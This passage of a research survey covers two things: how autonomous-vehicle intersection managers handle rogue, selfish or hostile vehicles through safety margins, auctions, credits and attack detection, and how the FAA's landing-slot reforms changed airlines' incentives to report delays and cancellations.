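Au and colleagues saw no obvious way to prevent collisions after every possible failure unless the manager let only one car into the intersection at a time. A group at Arizona State University later came close to doing that.

### Leaving room for a rogue vehicle

*R2IM* (Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a car as "rogue" if it strays from its expected position by more than a set distance. The definition covers faulty, selfish and adversarial cars. Cameras at the intersection can detect a rogue car whatever the cause, so nobody has to tell the three apart, at least while the danger lasts.

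The algorithm relies on each car's point of no return, the last place from which it can brake and still stay out of the intersection. Measured from the edge of the intersection to the centre of the car, this is at a distance of

d = v²/(2a) + L/2 + ρvₘₐₓ

where v is the car's speed, a its strongest braking, L its length and vₘₐₓ the speed limit. The delay ρ is the longest time that could pass between a car going rogue and the others reacting. A 5-metre car travelling at 20.1 metres per second (45 mph) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 31.4 metres, plus 2 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

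The manager schedules arrivals so that two conditions hold. First, when a car can no longer stop before the intersection, the next car must be too far back to reach it before the first has left, even if the next car speeds up to the limit. If the second car suddenly accelerates, the first therefore either clears the intersection in time or can still stop before entering. Second, the next car must still be able to stop when the first leaves the intersection, so if the first breaks down inside, the second stops at the line.

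Khayatian and colleagues also changed how a car responds when it receives no message. In the 2008 protocol, a car that misses the Emergency-Stop message carries on with its reservation. Under R2IM, the manager continually broadcasts whether there is an emergency, and a car that doesn't hear the broadcast in time assumes that there is one. It then brakes, or continues if it has passed its point of no return. A radio failure can therefore delay traffic, but it can't lead a car to assume that there is no emergency.

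Khayatian and colleagues proved that no accident can happen inside the intersection if only one vehicle goes rogue at a time. The proof does not cover the approach roads, where a rogue car might swerve into oncoming traffic. In 20 hours of simulated traffic, they made cars accelerate or stop unexpectedly 500 times. According to Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues*, 110 of these faults could have caused an accident, but none did. Tests with one-tenth-scale model cars also ended without collisions. A motion-capture system tracked the models to the millimetre, so the researchers added errors of up to 10 centimetres to imitate ordinary cameras.

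This protection uses up most of the time that reservations were meant to save. *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, a longer account of the work, compares R2IM with a traffic light on a 60-second cycle. R2IM let more cars through until traffic reached about one car every 20 seconds in each lane, but the traffic light did better above that. Dresner and Stone's crash experiments had about eight times that much traffic per lane. The simulators differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a busy intersection can't have both the close passes of the 2008 design and full protection against a car that might do anything.

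### Human drivers

A human driver can't send a request or follow a planned path to within a fraction of a second. Dresner and Stone therefore assume that a human-driven car is present anywhere one could be. The intersection keeps its traffic lights, and whenever a light is green or yellow, the manager treats every tile that a car from that lane could use as reserved. The yellow light lasts long enough for cars to clear those tiles. Automated cars may cross on green, or on red if they can get a reservation that avoids the tiles already reserved. Pedestrians and cyclists could use ordinary push-button signals.

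The delay depends on how much of the intersection the lights block. If a whole direction gets a green light at once, as at many ordinary intersections, automated cars facing a red light can only turn right. Dresner and Stone found that delays still fell as the share of automated cars rose, but only modestly. Giving one lane at a time a green light leaves automated cars much more room, but at an intersection with three lanes each way, a human driver must then wait for 11 other lanes to have their turn. When 5% of drivers were human, the average delay was far lower than with ordinary lights, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

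The crash experiments with 5% human drivers used a third of the traffic, because the intersection could not handle nearly as many cars with even that few humans driving. Fewer cars crashed in those runs, which Dresner and Stone credit to the wider gaps and to the simulated humans watching where they were going. The lighter traffic probably explains part of the drop too, since there were fewer cars to crash.

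The blocked tiles protect only human drivers who obey the lights. A driver who runs a red light has no tiles set aside and may collide with an automated car that has a valid reservation for the same space. The simulated human drivers always stopped if they could, so the experiments do not show how often this would happen.

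## Can selfish or hostile vehicles exploit an intersection manager?

An intersection manager bases its plans on what driver agents report. Dresner and Stone state that cars have "no incentive to misrepresent" when they will arrive or how fast they will be going, and Vasirani and Ossowski (2014) repeat the claim in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*. Neither paper explains why, but a reservation is valid only for the arrival time and speed it names, so a car that lies about either gets a slot it cannot use. However, the claim covers only two of the 15 fields in a request, and driver agents can still abuse those two to some extent.

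### Lying to get a slot

A car may gain by understating its distance, which the manager estimates from the arrival time and speed in the request. In the earlier example, the manager refused car B, which was behind car A, because its estimated distance of 70 metres was over the lane's limit of 48. Suppose B claims it will arrive in 3 seconds instead of 5. Its estimated distance is then 14 × 3 = 42 metres, so the manager considers the request. If the path is clear, B gets a reservation it cannot use, but the grant resets the limit to infinity, so B can then send a Change-Request with its real arrival time.

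B gains little from this, because it is still stuck behind A and will have to cancel unless A gets a reservation too. A selfish car therefore has only a weak reason to lie, much as Dresner and Stone assumed. A hostile car has a stronger reason, because it can hold tiles that A needs and so bring back the jam that the distance rule was written to prevent.

Booking early and cancelling is more tempting. The protocol's appendix limits each car to one reservation at a time. A car that already has one may change or cancel it, and the manager may ignore any other request. It may also ignore a message that a car sends before getting an answer to its last one. But cancelling is free. A selfish car can book the earliest slot it might conceivably reach and swap it later, and until then no other car can use those tiles. (Airlines with landing slots they no longer need pose a similar problem.)

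Some of Dresner and Stone's own driver agents did something like this, though they weren't designed to cheat. In moderate traffic, agents without the optimistic and pessimistic modes made about 166 reservations each, all permitted by the protocol, while agents with those modes made about one, again assuming that the table's row labels are swapped. The limit of one reservation at a time also depends on each car having only one identity. Dresner and Stone assume that messages are digitally signed so that corrupted ones can be detected, but they do not discuss cars that use several identities.

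A vehicle would gain the most by falsely claiming to be an ambulance. While an emergency vehicle is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to cars in that vehicle's lane, so that the traffic ahead of it clears. A false claim would benefit every car in the lying vehicle's lane and stop cars in the other lanes. Nothing in the simulation prevented this, because the claim was a single true-or-false field.

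Dresner and Stone propose that real emergency vehicles prove their status with a secret key, or with a pair of keys in a challenge and response. In the second method, the manager sends a fresh random number, the ambulance signs it with a private key, and the manager checks the signature with the matching public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next number will be different. Dresner and Stone leave the details to cryptographers. This should stop ordinary cars from posing as ambulances, but a key only identifies the vehicle, so an ambulance crew with no emergency could still claim one. Only a later check against dispatch records would expose the false claim.

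### Selling the right to cross

"First come, first served" takes no account of how urgently people need to cross. Vasirani and Ossowski's manager holds an auction instead, and each request includes a bid. The manager collects bids for a second, then spends another second searching for the set of compatible requests with the highest total bid. Finding the best set could take too long, so the manager accepts the best one it has found in that time. It confirms the winning requests and rejects the rest, but rejected cars may bid again. The auction is combinatorial because each car bids for a bundle of tiles at particular times, and the bundle is useless if any part of it is missing.

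Vasirani and Ossowski anticipated one form of booking and cancelling, in which a car bids high early to keep others away from a slot, then withdraws and tries to get the same slot for less. Under their rules, a car that withdraws a bid must make its next one at least as high. This rule removes the advantage for a car that wants to cross, but a car that only wants to obstruct others doesn't need to bid again.

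*Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the simulations. At a single intersection, drivers who bid more crossed sooner, but the average delay was longer than under "first come, first served", and the gap grew with traffic. Even a driver with unlimited money could not be sure of crossing without delay, because they could be stuck behind a poorer driver.

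Vasirani and Ossowski then simulated a network resembling Madrid's main roads, where each intersection's minimum price rose when demand exceeded capacity and fell otherwise. Average travel times were now shorter than under "first come, first served". But the comparison favors the auction, because drivers avoided crowded intersections when prices there rose, while drivers in the other runs took whichever route would be fastest on empty roads. Better routing may explain most of the gain.

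### Why an honest bid can be best

In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, each winner pays what it bid, which gives drivers a reason to hide how much they value a slot. Suppose a slot is worth 30 cents to car A and 20 to car B. If A bids 30 and wins, it gains nothing. If A bids 21, it gains 9 cents, but only if B bids no more than 20, which A has to guess. If everyone is guessing, the bids no longer show who is in the greatest hurry.

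A second-price auction removes the need to guess. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023) explains that the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three cars bid honestly, A wins, pays 20 cents and gains 10, while B and C gain nothing. The table shows what happens when one car misreports and the other two are honest.

| Car and true value | False bid | Result | Gain from false bid | Gain from honest bid |
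|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 30 cents | 50 | Wins, pays 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A, 30 cents | 15 | Loses to B | 0 | 10 |
| B, 20 cents | 35 | Wins, pays 30 | −10 | 0 |
| B, 20 cents | 12 | Loses to A | 0 | 0 |
| C, 10 cents | 25 | Loses to A | 0 | 0 |

A car can't gain by bidding dishonestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. This holds whatever the others bid, which makes the auction strategy-proof. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to cases with several winners by charging each participant for the loss it imposes on the others. The proof shows only which bid is best, so a badly written driver agent, or an LLM agent, might still choose a worse one.

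### When honesty stops paying

At a real intersection, another slot comes up a few seconds later. Suppose waiting for it would cost A 5 cents, so the later slot is worth 25 cents to A. If A bids only 15 now, B wins and drives away. In the next round A faces only C, so it pays 10 cents and gains 15, which is more than the 10 it would have gained by bidding honestly in the first round. But if car D arrives before the next round and bids 24, A pays 24 and gains only 1. A's best bid in the first round therefore depends on which cars are likely to arrive.

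*Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) reviewed six earlier designs. Only two made honest reporting the best strategy, and only on the assumption that no more cars would arrive. To test that assumption, the paper simulated a million cars at a four-lane intersection with VCG payments. Because the payments did not account for future arrivals, the mechanism almost always underestimated how long cars would wait. Some cars could reduce their total cost of waiting and payment by misreporting the value of their time.

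Rey and colleagues' own rule charges each car for the delay it is expected to cause cars already waiting and cars likely to arrive later. In one of their examples, a driver whose time is worth $7 an hour reaches a three-lane intersection where one car has bid more and another less. The driver's expected wait is 1.25 seconds, worth about 0.24 cents of the driver's time, and the charge is 0.45 cents. They proved that drivers minimize the expected sum of these two costs by honestly reporting what their time is worth. The proof requires the manager to know how often cars arrive and how drivers' valuations are distributed, which it would have to learn from experience. The proof also covers only one intersection, where each car bids once.

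Separate auctions also cause a problem because a journey usually involves several intersections. Suppose catching a train is worth 30 cents to a driver, who must get through two intersections quickly to catch it. Each slot is worthless without the other, so the driver can't bid honestly for either one alone. A driver who pays 12 cents for the first slot and loses the second auction has wasted that money. A joint auction could accept a single bid for both slots, but the manager would then have a much larger search to finish in its one second.

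None of this misreporting would cause a collision, because the manager still checks every winning request against the tiles that other cars have reserved. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, notes that auctions are safe as long as losing cars accept that they must wait, but that some cars could wait indefinitely if others keep outbidding them.

### Credits instead of money

In a money auction, the cars that wait longest will often belong to the people with the least money. A nurse who is late for a shift may need a slot more than a wealthy driver on a shopping trip but bid less. *CARMA* (2022), which concerns congestion at road bottlenecks, argues that tolls and tradable travel permits leave this unfairness in place. Rationing can fail too, as when Chinese cities restricted driving by number plate and wealthy people bought additional cars.

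Dresner and Stone suggested in 2008 that a driver might accept a long wait one day in exchange for a quick crossing on a more important day. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) developed a similar idea into a game played with credits called karma. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains the rules using priority lanes on a highway. Each driver starts with some karma, which nobody can sell, and bids it for access each day. The winners pay either their own bids or the lowest winning bid, and the losers receive karma that they can spend later.

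For example, suppose two drivers each start with 10 units of karma. One is in a hurry and bids 6, while the other bids 2. The higher bidder crosses first and gives 6 units to the other driver, leaving them with 4 and 16. The driver who waited can now win easily next time. Being rich doesn't help, and a driver who claims to be in a hurry every day soon runs out of karma.

The 2022 paper *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* proved that such a system has a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of bidding in which no driver gains by being the only one to change strategy. When drivers had similar needs and cared about the future, the outcome could be efficient and fair. The paper also tested drivers with different needs and proposed redistributing karma to correct some of the effects.

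This is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness because a driver's best bid depends on how others behave. Rey and colleagues do not classify the 2019 scheme as strategy-proof. *CARMA* acknowledges that its bidding is harder to implement than other policies and less intuitive for commuters. Karma also works best among people who meet repeatedly, since a tourist who will never return has little use for it. Anyone who could open a second account would get a second starting balance.

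### Jamming and false data

Prices and credits do little to deter an adversarial participant. An attacker could, for example, jam the radio link. Under the 2008 protocol, a car without a confirmation stays out of the intersection. Jamming should therefore not cause collisions, but it would delay traffic because the attacker can use this fail-safe default to block the road.

Bai, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Signal-free Intersections against Strategic Jamming Attacks*, modelled the cost. In their model, jamming delays messages, and the intersection responds by switching to a safety mode with wider gaps between cars. The number of cars that can cross per second is

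f = v/(2εδ² + d + βv)

where v is the speed, ε the largest unplanned change in speed, δ the time between updates, d the minimum gap and β the reaction time. Jamming makes δ longer, so f falls.

In their example, jamming cuts an intersection's capacity from 0.5 cars per second to 0.2, while cars keep arriving at 0.3 per second. A minute of jamming creates a queue of six cars, which takes another 30 seconds to clear. If the jamming lasted more than two-thirds of the time, the queue would grow without limit. Bai and colleagues assumed these numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure a real attack. The model does suggest one defence. If traffic is light enough for the safety mode to handle, jamming creates no queue, so the attacker has no reason to jam the intersection.

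False data can be worse than missing data, because it can make an unsafe plan look safe. If an attacker alters the positions or intended movements that the system receives, cars may collide or block one another. Encryption and authentication are the first defence, but they do not help once an attacker has got past them or controls a legitimate participant.

### Comparing reports with motion

*Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) presents a second line of defence based on an observer, which in control engineering is a model that runs alongside a real machine and predicts its sensor readings. Each car receives by radio the planned acceleration of the car ahead of it in the crossing order. It also measures how the two cars differ in speed and in distance from the intersection. The observer raises an alarm if these measurements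 differ from its predictions by more than noise and modelling errors could explain.

Keijzer and colleagues simulated two cars, 40 and 50 metres from the intersection, travelling at 8 and 10 metres per second. After half a second, an attacker began altering the message to the second car. The cars gradually drew closer and crashed at 4.8 seconds. The observer raised a brief alarm at 0.64 seconds and detected the attack steadily from 0.82 seconds, compared with 2.73 seconds for an earlier method. That left about four seconds to react, more than enough for a car at that speed to stop. Neither car reacted in the simulation, and Keijzer and colleagues left the response for later work.

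They also proved that the observer never raises a false alarm and that it detects any attack that is strong enough for long enough. The proof assumes that sensor noise, modelling errors and the size of the attack have known limits, and that the car's own measurements are trustworthy. An attacker who could falsify both the radio message and the measurements might make them agree, and an attack that stayed within the margin for noise could escape detection.

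### Staying safe when detection fails

*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) deals with attacks that a detector misses. In its system, a supervisor program decides which speeds each car may choose at every step. A detector adds up the differences between the reported positions and those the cars could have reached, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so some attacks will always get through.

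The supervisor allows for this by tracking every position where a car could be, instead of relying on a single report. It permits only speeds that would be safe from all of those positions. To keep the set of possible positions small, it assumes that no attack lasts longer than some maximum time. Either the latest report or the one sent that long before it must then be genuine. The supervisor can work forward from the older report to find where the car might be now.

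Ghafouri and Koutsoukos tested the idea with two cars approaching on different roads, each able to travel at 1 or 3 units per step. After one step, the second car was at position 4, but the attacker reported it at position 5. An ordinary supervisor accepted the report and allowed both cars to travel at speed 1, which could leave them unable to avoid a collision. The resilient supervisor treated both 4 and 5 as possible, so it ruled out that choice and made the second car go faster. The cars then crossed safely in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

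The protection reduces flexibility. When the supervisor had to allow for attacks lasting four steps or more, it let the cars choose which would go first but then held them to that choice until both had crossed. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos expect the method to extend to more cars by checking every pair, although the computation grows with the number of cars.

They also assume that the supervisor knows each car's true starting position, and that the attacker cannot invent cars or hide real ones. They consider this reasonable because roadside equipment could detect approaching cars independently. The 2008 manager has no such check on requests. An attacker who obtained valid identities could reserve tiles for cars that do not exist, and real cars would have to wait even though the intersection was empty.

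## What makes airlines report delays and cancellations?

If a car reserves part of an intersection and never arrives, a few seconds of road time are wasted. An unused landing slot in bad weather is a greater loss, because another flight, perhaps already an hour late, could have used it. The airline is usually the first to know that a plane has a fault or that it will cancel a flight, so the coordinator depends on its reports. Until the late 1990s, US airlines often had good reason not to report delays and cancellations.

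### How a ground delay program works

When fog, storms or a closed runway reduce how many aircraft can land at an airport, the FAA may start a ground delay program. Its command center, acting as the coordinator, sets a lower landing rate, such as 30 flights an hour instead of 60, and gives each incoming flight a landing slot. A flight's departure time is its slot minus its flying time, so a two-hour flight with a 3:00 slot waits at its departure airport until 1:00.

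Before 1981, aircraft took off whenever they were ready and circled near a congested airport until they could land (Butler, 1998, *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management*). Waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer than circling. It also gives air traffic something close to the intersection's fail-safe default, because a plane that has not taken off can wait without danger. International flights and flights already in the air are exempt from ground holds.

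San Francisco often needs these programs because of its morning fog. Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, counted them on 96 days in the first nine months of 1998. During a program, about 30 flights landed per hour on average, while the schedule called for as many as 47.

Each slot in effect belongs to the airline rather than the flight, so an airline may rearrange its flights among its slots. If it cancels one flight, it can move another into the empty slot.

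### The double penalty

Until 1998, the FAA assigned slots by a method called Grover-Jack, which ranked flights by their latest estimated arrival times. Those estimates depended partly on what the airlines reported, so reporting a delay could get a flight delayed again, which the airlines called the double penalty. Suppose a flight due at 12:00 had a mechanical fault that would delay it by an hour. If the airline reported this, the estimate moved to 1:00, and a program that added 30 minutes would then give the flight a slot at 1:30.

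The penalty could also spread to an airline's other flights. In an example from Butler, 11 flights from airlines A, B and C are heading for an airport that can land one every ten minutes. Flight A1 has a fault and cannot arrive before 7:30. The table shows the slots if A does not report the fault, after A rearranges its flights, and if A reports the fault before the program starts.

| Flight | Scheduled | A stays silent | A stays silent, then swaps | A reports the fault |
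|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 | 8:10 |
| A2 | 7:00 | 7:10 | 7:00 | 7:00 |
| B3 | 7:05 | 7:20 | 7:20 | 7:10 |
| B4 | 7:05 | 7:30 | 7:30 | 7:20 |
| B5 | 7:10 | 7:40 | 7:40 | 7:30 |
| B6 | 7:10 | 7:50 | 7:50 | 7:40 |
| A7 | 7:10 | 8:00 | 7:10 | 7:50 |
| C8 | 7:20 | 8:10 | 8:10 | 8:00 |
| B9 | 7:40 | 8:20 | 8:20 | 8:20 |
| C10 | 7:40 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 8:30 |
| A11 | 8:30 | 8:40 | 8:40 | 8:40 |

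If A stays silent, A1 gets a 7:00 slot that it cannot use. But A can give that slot to A2, move A7 up to 7:10 and put A1 in the 8:00 slot. A's flights then land a total of 70 minutes late. If A reports the fault, A1 drops down the ranking, A7 no longer has an early slot to move into, and A's total rises to 120 minutes. The three airlines' combined delay is 320 minutes either way, because A's extra 50 minutes are offset by reductions of 40 minutes for B and 10 for C.

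A cancellation had a similar effect. Suppose A cancels A1. If it reports this before the program starts, Grover-Jack drops the flight from the list, and A7 gets a slot at 7:50, 40 minutes late. If A waits until it has its slots, it can again move A2 and A7 up, and its only late flight is A11, by 10 minutes. Waiting reduces A's delay by 30 minutes but adds a total of 70 minutes to B's and C's delays and leaves the 8:00 slot unused.

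The FAA knew that airlines withheld information that would clearly cost them money, according to its explanation quoted in *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013). The paper also cites a 1996 memo in which the US Department of Transportation asked whether the system could detect an airline holding a slot it did not plan to use, whether the system should take that slot away, and whether airlines might invent flights to hold slots.

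### Ration-by-schedule

The first reform, ration-by-schedule, ranks flights by their originally scheduled arrival times, so a new report no longer changes an airline's share of the slots. In the example, A receives the 7:00, 7:10, 8:00 and 8:40 slots whether or not it reports A1's fault. It can make the same swaps in either case, so reporting the fault no longer adds to its total delay of 70 minutes.

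But A still has little reason to give up a slot. If it cancels A1 and moves A2 and A7 up, it is left with the 8:00 slot, which is too early for its only other flight, A11. Releasing the slot would help B and C without helping A.

### Compression

The second reform, an algorithm called compression, gives A a later slot in exchange for the one it gave up. The algorithm starts with the earliest vacant slot and looks for a later flight that could use it, from the airline that owns the slot. If there is none, it takes the first later flight from any other airline that could. That flight moves into the vacant slot, and the owner receives the slot the flight left. The algorithm then tries to fill that slot in the same way.

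Jensen applies both reforms to the same 11 flights after A cancels A1:

| Slot | Ration-by-schedule | A cancels A1 and swaps | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | A1 | A2 | A2 |
| 7:10 | A2 | A7 | A7 |
| 7:20–7:50 | B3, B4, B5, B6 | B3, B4, B5, B6 | B3, B4, B5, B6 |
| 8:00 | A7 | vacant | C8 |
| 8:10 | C8 | C8 | B9 |
| 8:20 | B9 | B9 | C10 |
| 8:30 | C10 | C10 | A11 |
| 8:40 | A11 | A11 | vacant |

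A11 cannot use the 8:00 slot, so C8 moves into it and A receives the 8:10 slot. A11 cannot use that one either, so B9 moves up and A receives 8:20. C10 then takes 8:20, and A receives the 8:30 slot, which A11 can use. The next table compares the total delays with those under the old method.

| Minutes of delay after A cancels A1 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, A reports after getting its slots | 10 | 150 | 100 | 260 |
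| Old method, A reports before the program | 40 | 100 | 80 | 220 |
| Ration-by-schedule and compression | 0 | 140 | 80 | 220 |

The reforms achieve the same total as an early report under the old method, but now A shares the benefit. A saves 10 minutes by releasing the slot, whereas it used to lose 30 by reporting early.

Airlines also have a reason to report early. Under the rules Butler describes, a flight could move up only if its new departure time was at least 30 minutes away. An airline that released a slot too late might therefore get nothing in return, because no flight could take it.

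### The evidence from San Francisco

The FAA introduced both reforms at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998 and extended them to all major US airports that September. Ball and Vossen report in *Quantifying and Reducing Demand Uncertainty in Ground Delay Programs* that the average time at which the FAA learned of a cancellation at San Francisco moved from 49 minutes after the flight's original estimated departure time to 44 minutes before it. This 93-minute gain is useful because the FAA plans only a few hours ahead.

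These figures describe the same cancelled flights, not flights from two different periods. NEXTOR's *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* (1998), a report by an FAA-funded group of university researchers, covers cancellations from January to May 1998. It compares when the FAA learned of them through the airlines' new messages with an estimate of when it would have learned without those messages. The estimate depends on how long the old system would have waited for a missing flight before treating it as cancelled. With a two-hour wait, the FAA would have learned of cancellations an average of 49 minutes after departure time. With no wait, the average would have been 19 minutes after, and the gain from the messages would shrink to 63 minutes. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) reports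 that experts considered two hours more realistic. NEXTOR found a similar gain at Newark, of 76 to 111 minutes.

Because both figures cover the same flights, a change in the weather or in the number of cancellations cannot explain the gap. However, the comparison doesn't show why the airlines sent the messages. The reforms removed a penalty for reporting, but they also came with a computer network that let airlines report a cancellation directly. Previously, airlines had to telephone or send a message substituting one flight for another. They might have reported earlier even if their incentives hadn't changed, because reporting had become easier.

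Some evidence suggests that the network mattered by itself. Ball and colleagues found that predictions of departure times for flights to San Francisco had begun to improve before the new slot rules took effect. Airlines had been sending data for several months by then, although they may have been preparing for the new rules. The FAA could have separated the two effects by introducing the network at some airports before changing the slot rules there.

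The savings from compression are easier to measure. Ball and colleagues found that it cut the delay the FAA assigned by an average of 12.7% across 539 programs up to July 1999. They estimated that airlines could have achieved about half of this reduction by swapping their own flights. Jensen, who counted swaps separately, attributed a 5.6% reduction to compression at four airports, which is consistent with that estimate. But some of the delay saved may have become airborne delay. NEXTOR found that airborne delays at San Francisco had risen since early 1997, mostly before the reforms began, and could not tell whether the reforms had helped or hurt.

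### When hiding a slot still pays

In some cases, an airline might still have done better by staying silent, which the averages would not show. Schummer and Vohra looked for such cases mathematically and first proved that an airline cannot gain under compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. The algorithm checks whether a flight can use a particular slot. A false no from the airline leaves the flight in a later slot than it could have had, and a false yes may give it a slot it cannot use.

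In this proof, an airline gains only if at least one of its flights moves up and none moves down. A real airline might be willing to delay a small plane to speed up a full one. It can also swap flights after compression. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) shows that an airline can exploit this by falsely claiming that one flight could arrive early, getting a slot for it, and then giving the slot to a different flight.

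Cancellations are a problem even under the narrow definition. Schummer and Vohra give an example with seven slots, numbered in time order. Airline A owns vacant slots 1 and 3, and B owns vacant slot 2. The number in each flight's name is its starting slot.

| Slot | Start | Earliest slot the flight can use | A releases slot 1 | A hides slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vacant (A) | – | B7 | hidden |
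| 2 | vacant (B) | – | C4 | B7 |
| 3 | vacant (A) | – | vacant | C4 |
| 4 | C4 | 2 | B5 | A6 |
| 5 | B5 | 4 | A6 | B5 |
| 6 | A6 | 4 | vacant | vacant |
| 7 | B7 | 1 | vacant | vacant |

If A releases slot 1, B7 takes it and A receives slot 7, which is useless. C4 then moves into B's slot 2, so B receives slot 4 and uses it for B5. A6 gets slot 5. If A instead hides slot 1 by leaving a cancelled flight in it, B7 takes slot 2. C4 has to use A's slot 3, so A receives slot 4 and uses it for A6. A6 lands one slot earlier than in the first case, while the other three flights each land one slot later.

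It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012), Schummer points out that an airline would have to do the calculations to find such a case, and that the FAA would eventually notice that the plane had never taken off. The calculations may be easier than they sound, since the reforms gave airlines the same flight data as the FAA and software for simulating programs. Checking whether the plane took off is a form of conformance monitoring, and it can expose the false claim, but perhaps too late for anyone else to use the slot.

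Schummer and Vohra proposed another algorithm, TradeCycle, which lets airlines trade for the slots they most want. Unlike compression, it guarantees that no group of airlines could all do better by trading only among themselves. However, they found a case where an airline could gain by hiding a slot under TradeCycle too.

### Why efficiency conflicts with honest reporting

Schummer and Abizada asked whether any rule could avoid these problems. In their model, each flight has an earliest slot it can use and a cost for every slot it has to wait, and each airline wants to minimize its total cost. They require the schedule to be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other schedule would make one airline better off without making another worse off. They also require that no airline end up worse off than it started.

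They then define three incentive conditions. Under the first, an airline cannot gain by delaying a flight or by claiming that it will be ready later than it will. Under the second, an airline cannot gain by misstating the cost of a flight's delay. Under the third, it cannot gain by destroying a vacant slot that it owns, as A did when it hid slot 1. They prove that any rule that always produces a Pareto-efficient schedule and leaves no airline worse off violates all three conditions.

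Their proof for the second condition needs only five slots, all occupied.

| Slot | Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Cost per slot of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | A3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | A4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B5 | 4 | 3 |

Both airlines can gain if A gives B slot 4 in exchange for slot 1. Moving B5 up saves B 3, and moving A4 back costs A 3. We still need to determine how far back B1 must go.

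If B1 moves to slot 2, B loses 1 on that flight and A saves 4 by moving A2 up. Overall, A gains 1 and B gains 2. If B1 moves to slot 3, B loses 2 on that flight and A saves 8, because both A2 and A3 move up. Overall, A gains 5 and B gains 1. These are the only two efficient schedules that leave neither airline worse off.

One of the airlines can gain by lying, whichever schedule the rule favors. If the rule would move B1 to slot 3, B can claim that B1's delay costs 2 per slot instead of 1. The trade would then appear to cost B 4 and save it only 3, so the rule must move B1 to slot 2, and B's true gain rises from 1 to 2. If the rule would move B1 to slot 2, A can claim that A2's delay costs only 1.5. The slot 2 trade would then appear to leave A worse off, so the rule must choose slot 3, and A's true gain rises from 1 to 5.

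The proofs for the other two conditions use examples with six and sixteen slots. In the sixteen-slot example, airlines A and B each own a vacant slot that could compensate C for taking part in a trade. One of them can hide its slot so that the other has to compensate C.

The theorems show that every such rule fails in at least one case, but not that airlines would often meet these cases or recognize them. They do give the FAA a reason not to ask airlines what delays cost them. The FAA would need that information to find every worthwhile trade, but asking for it would give airlines another thing to misreport. Another option is to have airlines pay for slots, as in the second-price auctions proposed for intersections. Schummer and Vohra report that airlines have avoided such markets, partly because they could price out small flights and give airlines a reason to hold slots for resale.

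### A rule that rewards cancelling

Schummer and Abizada therefore designed rules that do not try to find every trade. The rules adapt deferred acceptance, a method that Gale and Shapley published in 1962 for matching students to colleges. In deferred acceptance, participants hold on to their best offers so far and can drop them if better ones arrive.

The coordinator first sets a fixed priority list of airlines for each slot. It offers each airline the slots it already owns, and the airline keeps those it can best use and rejects the rest. The coordinator then offers each rejected slot to the highest airline on that slot's list that has not yet turned it down. An airline that accepts a better slot gives up one it was holding, which the coordinator then offers in the same way. When no airline wants any of the rejected slots, each airline arranges its flights among the slots it holds.

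In the seven-slot example, suppose every list ranks A first, B second and C third. B7 takes slot 1 and C4 takes slot 2. C no longer needs slot 4, so the coordinator offers it to A, which uses it for A6. If A hides slot 1, B7 and C4 each land one slot later, but A6 still gets slot 4. If the lists put B ahead of A, B5 gets slot 4 and A6 gets slot 5, again whether or not A hides slot 1. The priority list determines which airline gets slot 4, whereas under compression the slot went to whichever airline had given C a better one, and A could change which airline that was.

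Schummer and Abizada proved that an airline cannot gain by postponing the report of a cancellation under these rules, even if it later recovers the hidden slot for another flight. Postponing the report can only leave flights where they were or move them later. The result holds when the coordinator reruns the rules as new reports come in. Cancelling a flight never moves any remaining flight to a later slot, so the rules do not discourage airlines from cancelling. An airline also cannot gain by misstating its costs, because the rules use costs only to arrange each airline's flights within its own slots.

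A drawback of the rules is that they prevent some useful trades. In the five-slot example, each airline can use all its slots, so it keeps them, although either of the two trades would have helped both airlines. The rules also fail to stop every false report of a delay. Schummer and Abizada proved that no rule can do so if it fills usable gaps, leaves no airline worse off, and uses cost information only within each airline. But their rules guarantee that a false arrival time cannot move one of an airline's flights earlier without moving another later, so the airline would have to weigh one flight against the other to know whether the lie was worthwhile.

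The coordinator must also choose the priority lists, and the theorems hold for any choice. It could rotate the airlines, draw lots, or favor those that have had the most delay. Any of these could be controversial, since the lists determine which airline gets a slot that several want.

### Current practice

*Excess Delay from GDP* (Liu and Hansen, 2024) describes a process still much like the one from 1998. The FAA assigns slots with ration-by-schedule, the airlines cancel or swap flights, and compression fills the gaps. Airlines can now also request trades with one another through slot credit substitution, though Schummer and Vohra considered it unwieldy.

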